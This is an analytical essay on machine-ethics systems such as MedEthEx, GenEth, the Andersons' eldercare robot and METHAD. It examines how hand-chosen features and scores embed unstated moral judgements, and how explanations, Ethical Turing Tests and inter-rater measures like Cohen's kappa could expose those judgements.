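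Suppose the change is steady, and a missed dose does harm of degree 2 after eight hours. Each hour, the score for preventing harm then rises by a quarter of a point for notifying the overseer and falls by a quarter for not notifying. The difference between the two scores reaches 1, the usual bound on harm, after two hours. If the doctor had entered four hours instead of eight, the difference would reach 1 after one hour. The doctor's estimate therefore largely determines how long the device waits after a refusal before notifying the overseer.

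The Andersons' later eldercare robot uses a different method. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe its inputs as ten yes-or-no perceptions:

- low battery
- fully charged
- time for a medication reminder
- patient reminded
- medication refused
- no interaction
- patient persistently immobile
- patient engaged
- patient warned
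- warning ignored

A decision tree, which is a series of branching tests, takes the perceptions and gives scores for six actions on seven duties. A program built the tree from example situations and scores supplied by the project's ethicist. Ten perceptions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, though some make no physical sense, and each combination needs 42 scores. The tree therefore has to generalise from the ethicist's examples, just as the learned rule does. GenEth's contradiction prompts check the cases used to learn the rule, but they don't check the examples used to build the tree.

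In the worked case that Liao and colleagues publish, the battery is full, it is time for the patient's medicine, and the robot has reminded him but he has refused. The tree gives every action a 0 on two of the duties, minimizing non-interaction and preventing immobility. The table shows the scores on the other five, with the actions in the order in which the rule ranks them:

| Duty | Warn | Notify | Seek task | Charge | Engage | Remind |
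|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | -1 | -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimize harm | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Maximize good | -1 | -1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | 0 | -1 | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 |

The robot warns the patient that it will notify an overseer if he keeps refusing. Warning and notifying have the same scores except on autonomy, where warning scores one point higher. If the ethicist's examples had led the tree to give both actions -2 on autonomy, the actions would have tied, and the rule would not have favored warning the patient first.

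Two other scores look odd. Charging gets +1 for readiness although the battery is already full. Seeking a task, which means going back to a waiting position, gets +1 for doing good to the patient, while every other action gets -1. It's hard to see how leaving a patient who has refused his medicine does him any good.

The published clauses suggest that this strange score serves to cancel out the other one. As the table stands, the rule ranks seeking a task above charging. If every score in the "good" row were 0, that order would reverse, and the rule would favor topping up a full battery over waiting for work. Warning would still come first. The ethicist may have had a reason for both scores, but in this table "good to the patient" seems to work mainly as a label for the robot's default action, which is probably not what a family member would imagine on reading that the robot valued the patient's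 good.

The perceptions also leave out the medicine itself. In the GenEth session, the device was supposed to notify someone when a refusal would harm the patient, but not when the medicine would only make him a little more comfortable. None of the ten perceptions distinguishes these two refusals, so both patients would get the table above and a warning. With EthEl, the doctor could at least enter how much harm a missed dose would do.

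Wrong readings are another problem. The robot originally treated every perception as a fact, even if the battery sensor reported "low" and "fully charged" at once. Liao and colleagues propose extra rules for such conflicts. A low battery rules out a full one, but a full battery rules out a low one only if the battery is normal. If the battery is also known to be abnormal, the rules keep "low" and reject "fully charged". These rules can miss a mistaken reading that doesn't contradict another. If the patient says "not now" and the microphone software records a refusal, the robot will score it like any other refusal.

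### Risk and time outside the principle

GenEth leaves its "meta-features", time and probability, to whatever component supplies the scores. This makes engineering sense because an ethicist writing cases can't anticipate every dose and every hour. But the scores then depend on how that component weighs risk, which is partly a moral question.

Suppose a patient refuses a tablet and has a one-in-five chance of suffering harm of degree 1 without it. The only other consideration is his autonomy, which favours not notifying by 2 points. A cautious programmer might score the worst outcome that could reasonably happen, giving notifying +1 on harm and not notifying -1. The difference of 2 satisfies GenEth's clause for harm, so the device would notify the overseer. Another programmer might score the most likely outcome, which is no harm, and the device would not notify.

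A third programmer might use expected values, multiplying the harm by its probability *p*. The difference between the two actions would be 2*p*, or 0.4 for this patient, and the clause requires at least 1, so the device would keep quiet about any risk below 50%. That threshold comes from putting fractions into a rule whose bounds GenEth learned from whole numbers, and no ethicist chose it.

All three programmers could truthfully say that they had installed the ethicists' principle unchanged.

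### METHAD and its twenty inputs

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), a group based at the Technical University of Munich, made the most developed attempt to widen the inputs for clinical ethics. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* describes METHAD, a program they built to advise on whether to carry out a medical intervention. They wanted it to cover many kinds of dilemma, whereas MedEthEx covered only one. METHAD doesn't learn clauses, so it isn't a principle-induction system in the Andersons' sense, but it also represents a patient as a list of numbers.

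The team identified twenty inputs by studying what clinical ethics committees usually discuss. The user enters the patient's current state of health and likely future without treatment, then the possible gains and losses in life expectancy and quality of life, with the probability of each. A slider records whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one. The user also answers questions about how much risk the patient will accept, how capable he is of deciding, whether he is of age, how well any written instructions fit the situation, and how well a relative or other surrogate knows his wishes. Staff can enter the answers alone or with the patient.

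METHAD uses a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a small network in which every node has a name, such as "autonomy" or "beneficence". Each node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, multiplies each by a weight as it does so, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,x_j^{(t)}\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of node *j*, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to node *i*, and σ is an S-shaped function. The network repeats this calculation until its values settle. An output near 1 is a recommendation for the intervention, and an output near 0 is a recommendation against it. Ethicists on the team gave feedback on which concepts to include and how to connect them. A genetic algorithm then chose the weights by repeatedly combining and mutating the best sets it had found so far.

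Some of these inputs are clearly better than MedEthEx's. The form has a separate entry for probability, so a reviewer can see that the doctor thought a harm unlikely. Capacity has four levels instead of two, although Meier and colleagues call this experimental because clinical practice usually treats capacity as yes or no.

Other inputs leave the difficult judgment to whoever fills in the form. The user has to enter a figure for quality of life and can choose which questionnaire to get it from. Meier and colleagues note that outsiders often underestimate how good life is for people with disabilities. A doctor who enters the figure without asking the patient could easily make it too low, and METHAD would use it anyway. The program also leaves out justice, because the team found no agreed theory of how to distribute medical resources. If a treatment costs too much, the user has to deal with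 that separately.

The training data consisted of 69 cases from medical ethics textbooks and casebooks, plus variants in which the team changed one value at a time. Where a book suggested no solution, the institute's ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend. The team repeatedly trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. It agreed with the team's answers in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. The test results varied considerably by category:

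| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Three mental health cases are too few to establish anything, and a small network from 2022 is weak evidence of what current systems could do. A more lasting problem is that the team entered each case's inputs and its answer at the same time. Someone who knows that the book recommends accepting a refusal may, without meaning to, rate the patient's capacity a little higher. The 75% therefore measures how well METHAD combines inputs that the team prepared, not whether a doctor at the bedside, who doesn't know the answer, would enter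 the same ones.

METHAD performed especially poorly when competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline a blood transfusion. It consistently scored treatment against their will 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many training cases, the prospect of a long, good life with few side effects was a strong reason to treat, and the network did not easily learn that a refusal could override it. The team reduced the error by adding case variants in which autonomy was decisive. Unlike MedEthEx, which has a clause protecting fully autonomous refusals, METHAD had to learn that protection through its weights.

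Adding cases worked because the form already had an input for capacity. Meier and colleagues acknowledge the danger of leaving out an input that matters. Without an input for losses in quality of life, they explain, METHAD would learn to recommend an extra year of life even for a patient who could gain it only through excruciating pain.

*Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022), a commentary on the paper in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, compares METHAD with the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, in which a moral judgement combines evaluations of the person acting, the action, and its results. By that standard, METHAD's form covers results in detail but includes little about the people involved. For example, it records how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes, but not whether the surrogate will inherit the patient's house.

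*Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?*, Meier and colleagues' reply to the commentaries, whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, separates specific criticisms of how METHAD was developed from the general question of whether anyone should use such systems. The two are hard to keep apart. If the form has no place for the surrogate's motives, that is both a flaw in its development and a reason not to rely on METHAD when a surrogate is deciding. Meier and colleagues did not intend METHAD to run unsupervised in the foreseeable future. IEAI's *METHAD*, the project page of the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, lists the work as finished.

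### From sentences to facts

Forms and sensors limit what a system can take in, and an obvious alternative is to give it text. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, proposed a customer-service chatbot that learns which replies are unethical. During training, a person enters requests and replies, with an ethical verdict on each reply. The system converts the sentences into logical facts, and an ILP program learns rules from the facts and verdicts.

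The first answer advertises a product as a healthy way to lose weight without supporting evidence, and the trainer marks it as unethical. From this one example, the program learns the rule that every answer is unethical. After a second answer, which has evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers without evidence. The third answer says customers will become fat without the product. The facts recorded for it are that it exploits emotions and spreads a false belief.

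A program can convert "without our product you become fat" into logical notation, but the grammar doesn't show that the claim is false or that it exploits anyone. Somebody has to know something about the product and make a judgement about fear. Converting language into logic therefore requires some moral judgement, and Dyoub and colleagues report no measure of how accurately a program can do the conversion.

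They also fixed the permitted conditions beforehand: lack of evidence, spreading a false belief and exploiting emotions. After a fourth case, in which a reply exploits emotions without spreading a false belief and the trainer accepts it, the learned rules object only to unsupported claims and false beliefs. A frightening but true advertisement would pass. (The paper's review of earlier systems describes MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of its duties. That is a mistake, since its clauses never add scores across duties.)

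*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior Under the Supervision of an Ethical Teacher* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) applies the method to a care home. In the first example, a resident asks a robot called Hal to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Hal consults Robin, a human teacher, who asks whether Dave is diabetic and helps Hal annotate what it has observed. Hal learns that taking insulin from a person is unethical unless Hal's records establish that he is not diabetic. In the second example, Hal learns that helping a person leave his room is unethical if he is positive for COVID-19.

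These rules handle missing information in opposite ways, because the logic treats a fact as false when nothing establishes it. Hal may not take Dave's insulin if nobody has recorded whether Dave is diabetic, but may take him to the bar if nobody has recorded whether he has COVID-19. The difference comes from the names of the features, "not diabetic" and "positive". If the designers had used "diabetic" instead of "not diabetic", the rule learned from the same residents could have let Hal take insulin from anyone whose condition nobody had recorded.

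Neither rule covers Dave's consent. Once Hal knows that Dave isn't diabetic, the insulin rule doesn't forbid taking the insulin without asking him.

In another example, the scorer again has to account for time. A resident called Sara tested positive two days ago and wants to go to the gym. The rule applies only if she is positive *now*, so the scorer has to decide that a two-day-old result still counts. That seems sensible, but it would be much less obvious after ten days. The 2022 paper presents these examples as ongoing work and, like the 2019 one, gives no accuracy figures.

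### Language models as scorers

Large language models can take over much of this annotation, as one did in the 2025 system by Yang and colleagues. A hospital could similarly give a model the patient's notes and the MedEthEx definitions, ask it for three scores, and pass those scores to the learned rule.

This would remove some of the limits of the older systems. The model could detect that a patient's infection is contagious, or that his brother answered every question for him, even if no designer had written a question about either. It could also ask the doctor for missing information. But if the answer must still be three numbers, none of them represents the contagion. The model can leave it out or raise the score for harm to the patient. Raising that score would produce more sensible advice, but only because the score was false.

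An overall accuracy figure for such a scorer would reveal little about its advice. The 18 MedEthEx cases show why. Suppose all 18 are equally common, and the scorer gets one feature wrong 10% of the time, by one level, while getting the other two right. With three levels for harm and benefit and two for autonomy, the effect on the advice is:

| Feature with a 10% error rate | Share of cases with the wrong advice |
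|---|---|
| Autonomy | 7.8% |
| Harm | 1.7% |
| Benefit | 0.8% |

Each of these scorers would get 96.7% of its individual scores right, yet the one that misjudges autonomy would give wrong advice more than nine times as often as the one that misjudges benefit. Experts are also most likely to disagree about how to score autonomy. A useful test would therefore report, for each feature, the scorer's accuracy and how often independent experts agree.

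It's also harder to identify who set the conversion. Ethicists set it for the questionnaire, but when a language model is used, the company that trained it, whoever wrote the instructions and whoever wrote the notes all contribute. A doctor who writes that a patient "insists" on refusing might get a different score from one who writes that he "has decided" to refuse. If the hospital replaces the model with a newer version, the scores may change while the published rule stays the same.

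The language model can write an explanation for every score, which a reviewer may find useful. But the same model generates the explanation, which may not describe how it produced the score. A reviewer can trace a questionnaire's score back to the answers, whereas a language model computes its score using billions of numerical weights. The Andersons avoided an opaque rule by choosing ILP, but the scores used to represent each case would now be opaque.

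### Named features that carry unnamed information

Machine-learning researchers have a design that seems to solve this. A *concept bottleneck model* is a neural network that has to predict a set of named features before it can predict the final answer. To identify a bird, for instance, it first estimates the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak, and then names the species from those estimates alone. For an input *x*, such as a patient's notes, the two stages are

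$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the list of predicted features and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. People supply the correct features for the training examples. A doctor can then look at $\hat{c}$, correct a feature that seems wrong and see whether the verdict changes. If *f* were a GenEth rule, this would be a principle-induction system with an automatic scorer.

The design has a known weakness called *leakage*, in which a predicted feature carries information other than what its name describes. It arises most easily when the features are fractions and the two stages learn together. Suppose two patients refuse treatment and both decisions are fully autonomous, so the correct value for each is 1. The network gives the first patient 0.95 and the second, who once had treatment for depression, 0.80. If the training verdicts came from doctors who often overrode patients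 with a psychiatric history, the second stage can learn to accept a refusal only at 0.90 or above. It then overrides the second patient because of his history, although the form has no feature for psychiatric history and anyone reading the two autonomy values would take both to mean "probably autonomous".

A tester can check for this by replacing the predicted features with the correct ones. If the network then matches the training verdicts less well, the second stage was probably relying on something besides the named features. In this example, both patients would get a 1, and the network could no longer treat them differently.

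Whole-number scores offer some protection. If the system rounds 0.95 and 0.80 to 1 before passing them to the rule, the difference between them disappears. To treat the second patient differently, the scorer would have to give him a 0, which a doctor who knew him could see was wrong. With rounding, hidden information can therefore affect the decision only by changing a whole-number score, which somebody can dispute. Rounding also discards the scorer's uncertainty, which a doctor might have wanted to know about.

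Training the scorer only on ethicists' scores and learning the rule separately also helps, because training then doesn't push the scorer to adjust a feature to suit a verdict. Separate training doesn't remove prejudice already in the scores. If the ethicists rated the autonomy of patients with a psychiatric history too low, an accurate scorer will learn to do the same, and replacing its predictions with the ethicists' own scores won't reveal the prejudice.

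People who assign scores by hand can also produce something like leakage. The METHAD team could have let a textbook's answer influence a patient's capacity rating, and the eldercare robot's score for "good to the patient" seems to record which action is the default. The ethicist who made the robot's examples could at least explain that score if asked.

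## What explanations and tests reveal about the features

A patient's family can rarely question the ethicist who chose a robot's scores, so the content of the system's own explanations matters a lot. Anderson and Anderson call their principles "auditable". A reviewer can trace a clause to its training cases and find out where they came from. Anderson and Anderson also want those cases to justify the robot's action by analogy.

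### From a warning back to its scores

Liao and colleagues worked out a formal explanation for the eldercare robot, whose original software couldn't explain its choices. Their example is the patient who has refused his medicine, where the robot warns him that it will notify an overseer. They use *assumption-based argumentation*, a form of logic in which a conclusion stands unless another argument defeats one of its assumptions. It works in three steps:

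1. For each action, the program assumes that the action's scores are acceptable and concludes that the robot should take that action.
2. If a clause makes one action preferable to another, the clause and the preferable action's scores together form an argument against accepting the other action's scores.
3. The robot takes the action whose scores no argument defeats.

Compare warning the patient with charging the battery. Warning is ahead by 2 on minimizing harm, behind by 1 on autonomy, behind by 1 on readiness and level on everything else. This meets the seventh of the rule's ten clauses, which requires an action to be:

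- ahead by at least 1 on minimizing harm
- at least level on preventing immobility
- behind by no more than 1 on honouring commitments
- behind by no more than 2 on doing good to the patient

Charging therefore loses. No clause makes any other action preferable to warning, so the warning stands.

Liao and colleagues also explain in words that satisfying the duty to minimize harm, even while violating autonomy, is preferable to satisfying the duty to maintain readiness. A more serious violation of autonomy would not have changed the result, because the seventh clause sets no limit on autonomy, but a relative who heard this explanation might assume otherwise. Under the same clause, notifying the overseer is preferable to charging even though it scores -2 on autonomy.

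The explanation relies on the scores but does not justify them. If the relative asks why a warning scores -1 on autonomy, the only answer is that the decision tree produced that number from the ethicist's examples. The program allows arguments about perceptions, since a reading of "low battery" can defeat a reading of "fully charged". But Liao and colleagues include no rules that lead from a perception to a score, so nobody can use their system to argue that a score is wrong.

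The formal account also has no argument for reminding the patient again, because Liao and colleagues construct arguments only for actions that satisfy at least one duty, and reminding scores 0 or less on all seven. The relative would probably most naturally ask why the robot threatened to report the patient instead of asking him once more, and the account doesn't explain why.

This shortcut could even justify the wrong action. Suppose a frail patient is leaning on the robot. Standing still scores 0 on every duty, while driving off to charge scores +1 on readiness and -2 on minimizing harm. The rule prefers standing still. But standing still satisfies no duty, so the system contains only the argument for charging, and nothing defeats it. If the scorer had given standing still +1 for preventing a fall, the explanation would have matched the decision. The explanation depends on where the scorer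 put the zero, even though the rule uses only the differences between scores.

### The cases behind a clause

Liao and colleagues leave linking clauses to training cases for future work, but GenEth already has a version of this. According to Anderson and Anderson, a user can select a clause and display every case that meets it.

In the driving example, this leads from the collision clause to the case of a driver with a bale of hay ahead and another vehicle close behind. That case meets the clause but gives no reason to keep it, because taking control there is also ahead by 4 on preventing harm, which the finished rule covers in a separate clause. Without the collision clause, the rule would still give the right verdict in all six training cases.

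The choice of clause also affects the explanation the driver would get. The graph that Anderson and Anderson describe links this case only to the collision clause. A driver who asked why the car took over would learn about a one-point difference in damage to vehicles but not about a four-point difference in harm to people.

A reviewer who looks up a training case finds more scores there too. The ethicist's verdict on the bale of hay may be obviously right, but it doesn't explain why the collision scores -1 if the car takes control and -2 if it doesn't.

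### What a patient could dispute

If the doctor doubts that the patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons is making a fully autonomous decision, one score changes by one point. That change is enough to make MedEthEx advise the doctor to try again. The advice rests on the third and fourth clauses, which come from the cases of the man who denied that he had cancer and the man whose depression had made him refuse facial surgery.

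The patient could fairly reply that, unlike the patients he is being compared to, he is neither in denial nor depressed. His case resembles theirs only because the doctor has already scored his decision as less than fully autonomous, so the comparison can't support that score.

Now suppose the doctor tells him, "Your decision was not fully autonomous." He may accept the rule and agree that the infection will probably kill him. What he disputes is the autonomy score, but the sentence could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different reply:

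- If the doctor thinks he doesn't understand the infection, he can explain it back to her.
- If she thinks his congregation is pressuring him, he can offer to talk to her alone.
- If she thinks an irrational fear is driving him, he has to defend his religious beliefs, and it's hard to see what would count as success.

If the hospital kept the doctor's answers to MedEthEx's questionnaire, she could tell the patient which criterion he had failed to meet, but not how much understanding or freedom would have been enough.

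Another problem is that accepting a refusal scores +1 when the health worker *believes* the decision isn't fully autonomous. Under this definition, the score is correct even if the decision was autonomous, as long as she believed otherwise, so the patient has to change her mind. MedEthEx only recommends another conversation, which gives him a chance to do so, but a device that notified an overseer on the same grounds would act before he could reply.

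### What the ethicists' answers test

Explanations are based on the scores already assigned, but a test could check those scores by asking people about the original situations. Anderson and Anderson ran what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's.

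One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 responses, or about 85%. The one who agreed least often did so on 21 questions.

A majority of the five ethicists sided with the program on every question, but on six of the 28 questions that majority depended on the project's own ethicist. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any question, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six. Anderson and Anderson stress the majorities as evidence of a consensus, but these splits suggest weaker agreement.

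The most disputed dilemma was whether to accept a patient's refusal, which is the one MedEthEx deals with. Anderson and Anderson reasonably reply that people are less likely to hand such a sensitive decision to an autonomous system. A single judgement about autonomy also influences the advice more in this dilemma than in the others.

Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases, which don't test the scores. GenEth's rule reproduces the project's verdict on every training case whatever the scores are, as long as the scores don't create a contradiction. So if an outside ethicist disagrees with the program on one of these questions, she is disagreeing with the project's verdict.

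A very different list of features could do equally well on the six driving cases. Suppose the driving system had only two duties, to minimize danger to people and to respect the driver's autonomy. The scorer would count weaving and reckless speeding as dangers, but would count delay as the greater danger to the passenger on the way to hospital. The system would choose the less dangerous action, or the one that better respected autonomy if the danger was equal. This rule gives the right verdict in all six cases. But the system would leave Arvan alone when he tests his steering on an empty road, whereas under the published rule it would take the wheel.

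The 11 new questions are more informative because the ethicists read ordinary sentences, while somebody had to turn those sentences into scores before the program could answer. If a score badly misrepresented the situation, the ethicists' answers might differ from the program's. The test can therefore reveal bad scoring, but only on these questions.

One of the cases describes a driver, alone in the car, who begins to brake for a bale of hay in the lane. Anderson and Anderson don't publish the scores for this case, and the published rule could give any of three answers.

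| How the scorer reads the question | Lead for taking control | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The driver will stop in time without help | None, except -2 on autonomy | Leave the driver in control |
| The car would reduce the damage, but nobody is in danger | 1 on collision, -2 on autonomy | Tie |
| The car would also save the driver from injury | 1 on collision, 2 on harm, -2 on autonomy | Take control |

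Suppose the program would leave the driver in control, and an ethicist says the car should take over. She may think the score is wrong because the car would brake better than the driver. She may worry that hay scattered across the road will endanger the next driver, a risk that isn't on the list of features. Or she may accept every score but think autonomy matters less than the rule implies. The test records the same disagreement in all three cases, so the designers can't tell from it what to fix.

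Arvan argues that the system's agreement with people may reflect how simple the questions were. Almost any sensible list of features would lead a system to conclude that a car should brake for a pedestrian. He adds that counting matches ignores how serious each error is, since a system that agrees with people 99% of the time could still do something horrifying in the remaining 1%. The test could also fail to reveal a missing feature, because the omission may change the answer only in unusual cases, and 11 new questions across four domains can't include many of those.

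### Rewording the questions

Anderson and Anderson think the result would improve if the questions reflected the ethical features "more pointedly". They may be right. The question about the bale of hay gives no speed or distance, so an ethicist may imagine a different situation from the one the scorer had in mind. Their disagreement would then be weak evidence about the rule, and adding the missing facts would improve the test.

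But there is another way to reword a question. Compare these two versions of the antibiotic case:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He will probably die without it.
- A patient makes a fully autonomous decision to refuse a treatment that would prevent severe harm.

An ethicist who reads the first version has to decide whether the man's faith limits his freedom to choose. Agreement would very likely rise with the second version, but only because it already contains the scorer's judgement on that question. Further facts about the speed of the car or the patient's beliefs would help the ethicist judge the scores, whereas words such as "fully autonomous" presuppose that the scores are right.

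### Three claims about hidden judgements

Calling a moral judgement in these systems "hidden" can mean at least that nobody recorded it, that somebody recorded it without giving a reason, or that learning can't revise it. These three complaints are independent, and they apply differently to the two systems.

| Complaint | MedEthEx | GenEth |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the judgement | Mostly false for the training cases | Mostly false for the training cases |
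| The record gives no adequate reason | Largely true | Largely true |
| Learning can't revise it | True | Partly true |

The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because Anderson and colleagues published MedEthEx's duties, the meaning of each score and all four training cases. GenEth also keeps its features and scores in a database that users can inspect. Most criticisms in the earlier sections were possible only because the Andersons published so much.

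Some judgements go unrecorded. A MedEthEx scorer combines the intensity and duration of a harm in her head. In GenEth, the ethicist widened the scale for benefit when she could have added a feature for relief from debilitating symptoms. The finished record contains a scale from -2 to +2, but the database Anderson and Anderson describe has no entry for the alternative.

The second complaint is the most serious. The Andersons explain some choices, such as why MedEthEx never uses -2 for autonomy. But a GenEth case contains only features, degrees and a verdict, so it gives no reason for calling a dying man's lost months "some harm". The case for trusting the numbers is that ethicists considered them. Liao and colleagues seem to regard this as sufficient, since they criticise a rival system for using values that its designers chose arbitrarily, without ethicists' consideration.

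These explanations have some value, and every justification has to stop somewhere. Ross himself stopped at a considered opinion. But these explanations stop just before the point people are most likely to dispute. The patient needs to know why the doctor thinks his decision isn't autonomous, and probably doesn't need a defence of the idea that doctors should respect autonomous decisions.

The third complaint is true of MedEthEx, whose learner could not revise the duties and scores it was given. GenEth improves on this because a contradiction can lead the ethicist to revise the features or their ranges, although many errors don't prompt a revision.

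GenEth also lets a user rename a feature without entering any new case. Renaming doesn't change any bound or verdict, so the learner can't detect a misleading name. If the feature named for the robot's duty to do good to the patient actually records which action is the default, training will never reveal the mismatch.

### Whether other methods avoid the problem

The Andersons could reply that every method has to describe its cases. A judge relies on a statement of facts, and a clinical ethics committee relies on a doctor's summary. Both descriptions leave things out and use words like "insisted" that contain some evaluation.

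Guarini's neural network for judging acts of killing and letting die (2006) strengthens the reply. Guarini coded each case by hand before training, so the network relied on a person's choice of which motives and consequences to consider. GenEth is easier to criticise because, unlike Guarini's network, it produces a rule that people can read.

The reply shows that the Andersons' method isn't unusually bad, but it doesn't make the scores easier to check. A detailed description also gives a reader more to dispute than a score does. A committee member who reads that a patient "seemed afraid of his pastor" can ask what the doctor saw, but if she reads only a +1 for autonomy, she first has to ask for the details of the case.

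In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton argued that simple models aren't always easier to interpret than neural networks. To perform about as well, a simple model often needs inputs that people have heavily engineered by hand. A reader can then follow the calculation but may struggle to understand what goes into it.

Lipton's argument is mainly about linear models and applies only partly here, because GenEth's features have familiar names, while an engineered input in a statistical model may be a complicated formula. But a familiar name can make a score look simpler than it is. "Respect for autonomy: +1" looks like a measurement, although in MedEthEx it summarises a judgement about understanding, outside pressure and irrational fear. The learned rule is short partly because the scorer has already made such judgements.

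Anderson and Anderson's best answer is that their format can show whether ethicists disagree about features, degrees or weights. It does this well in their dispute with Hooker and Kim about the medication reminder, where the disagreement is over whether notifying an overseer scores -1 or 0 on autonomy. Two people arguing in ordinary language about whether a robot should report a patient might take much longer to identify that difference.

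The format doesn't always separate the three kinds of disagreement clearly. One ethicist might count the cancer patient's extra months as a great benefit, and another as some benefit and some harm. They appear to disagree about both features and degrees, but they may value the months equally and differ only in how they fill in the form.

The Andersons' test didn't use this ability either. It collected answers to the questions but not the ethicists' scores, so the 17 disagreements remain unexplained. The learning method also discards much of what the format could reveal, because it trains only on cases where ethicists agree about the features, the degrees and the right action. Someone who reads the finished rule can't tell which cases were left out because the ethicists disagreed.

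Anderson and Anderson mention one possible remedy, which is to attach a probability to a clause to reflect the size of the majority behind its training cases. A doctor would then know that a piece of advice rested on a vote of three to two, but not whether the two dissenters rejected the verdict because they weighed autonomy differently or because they didn't think the patient's decision was autonomous.

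## Ways to open the features and scores to challenge

One way to find out whether experts disagree about the scores is to ask several people to score each case separately.

### Two scorers and a written manual

A hospital using MedEthEx could write a scoring manual that starts with the published definitions and fills in the gaps. It might specify that dying early counts as a harm but not also as a lost benefit, that "likely" means more than an even chance, and that a congregation puts pressure on a patient only if he fears its reaction. Each of these rules is a moral choice, and writing it down lets anyone read it and object. Two people would then score every case independently, without knowing the right answer.

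The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who both give +2 most of the time will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* is a standard statistic that corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the scorers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out scores at random but at their usual rates, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

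A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose scorers A and B rate the autonomy of 50 refusals:

| | B gives +2 | B gives +1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives +2 | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| A gives +1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 patients, or 80%. But A gives +2 to 84% of patients and B to 80%, so they would agree on 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 70.4% by chance alone. Kappa is therefore (0.80 - 0.704) / (1 - 0.704), or about 0.32. The table also shows that they agree much less often when autonomy is in doubt. At least one scorer doubted the autonomy of 14 patients, but both doubted it for only four.

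Kappa depends on how common each score is. If each scorer had used +1 and +2 equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60, so the hospital should publish the whole table.

The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test roughly shows how often ethicists agree on verdicts. Pairs of the four outside ethicists gave the same answer about 77% of the time, assuming that when two dissented on a question, they chose the same alternative. If the answers had split evenly between two options, kappa would be about 0.54. Agreement on the scores could be higher or lower, because two ethicists can reach the same verdict from different scores.

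### Scores that agree and scores that are right

Two scorers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows the social sciences' distinction between *reliability*, whether repeating a measurement gives similar results, and *validity*, whether it measures the right thing.

One of their examples comes from American health care. Some programs offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and the models that select these patients use the cost of their care to estimate need. Two clerks would read the same cost off the same bill, so the measurement is very reliable. But care for Black patients had often cost less than care for white patients with similar needs, because Black patients had less access to it. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

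*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, links unreliable measurements to random errors and invalid ones to systematic errors. Adding scorers helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out. It doesn't help if all the scorers have learned from the same manual that fear of divine punishment is irrational. They could then give every devout patient a +1 for autonomy and still have a kappa close to 1.

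Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, and several of them suggest practical tests of an autonomy score:

- *Convergent validity*: do the scores correlate with an established measure of the same thing, such as a formal assessment of the patient's capacity to decide?
- *Discriminant validity*: do the scores also pick up something they shouldn't? Scorers could rate two versions of the same refusal, one by a patient with a mild infection and one by a patient with a fatal one.
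- *Consequential validity*: what happens to people when a hospital uses the scores? If members of one religion get +1 far more often than other patients, somebody should find out why.

The second test would take little work, and it would show whether scorers were counting danger twice. But it can't settle whether the two scores *should* differ, as a defender of the sliding scale would say they should. Jacobs and Wallach call a concept like this "essentially contested", and recommend that designers state which understanding of it they are trying to measure. Otherwise a dispute about values can look like a technical dispute about measurement.

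They leave agreement between raters out of their framework because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. But it is very relevant to MedEthEx, where a person does the measuring.

### Letting the people affected choose

Scorers can only score the features on the list. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to give the people affected by an algorithm more control over it. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organizations such as food pantries. Staff decided by hand where each donation went, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations.

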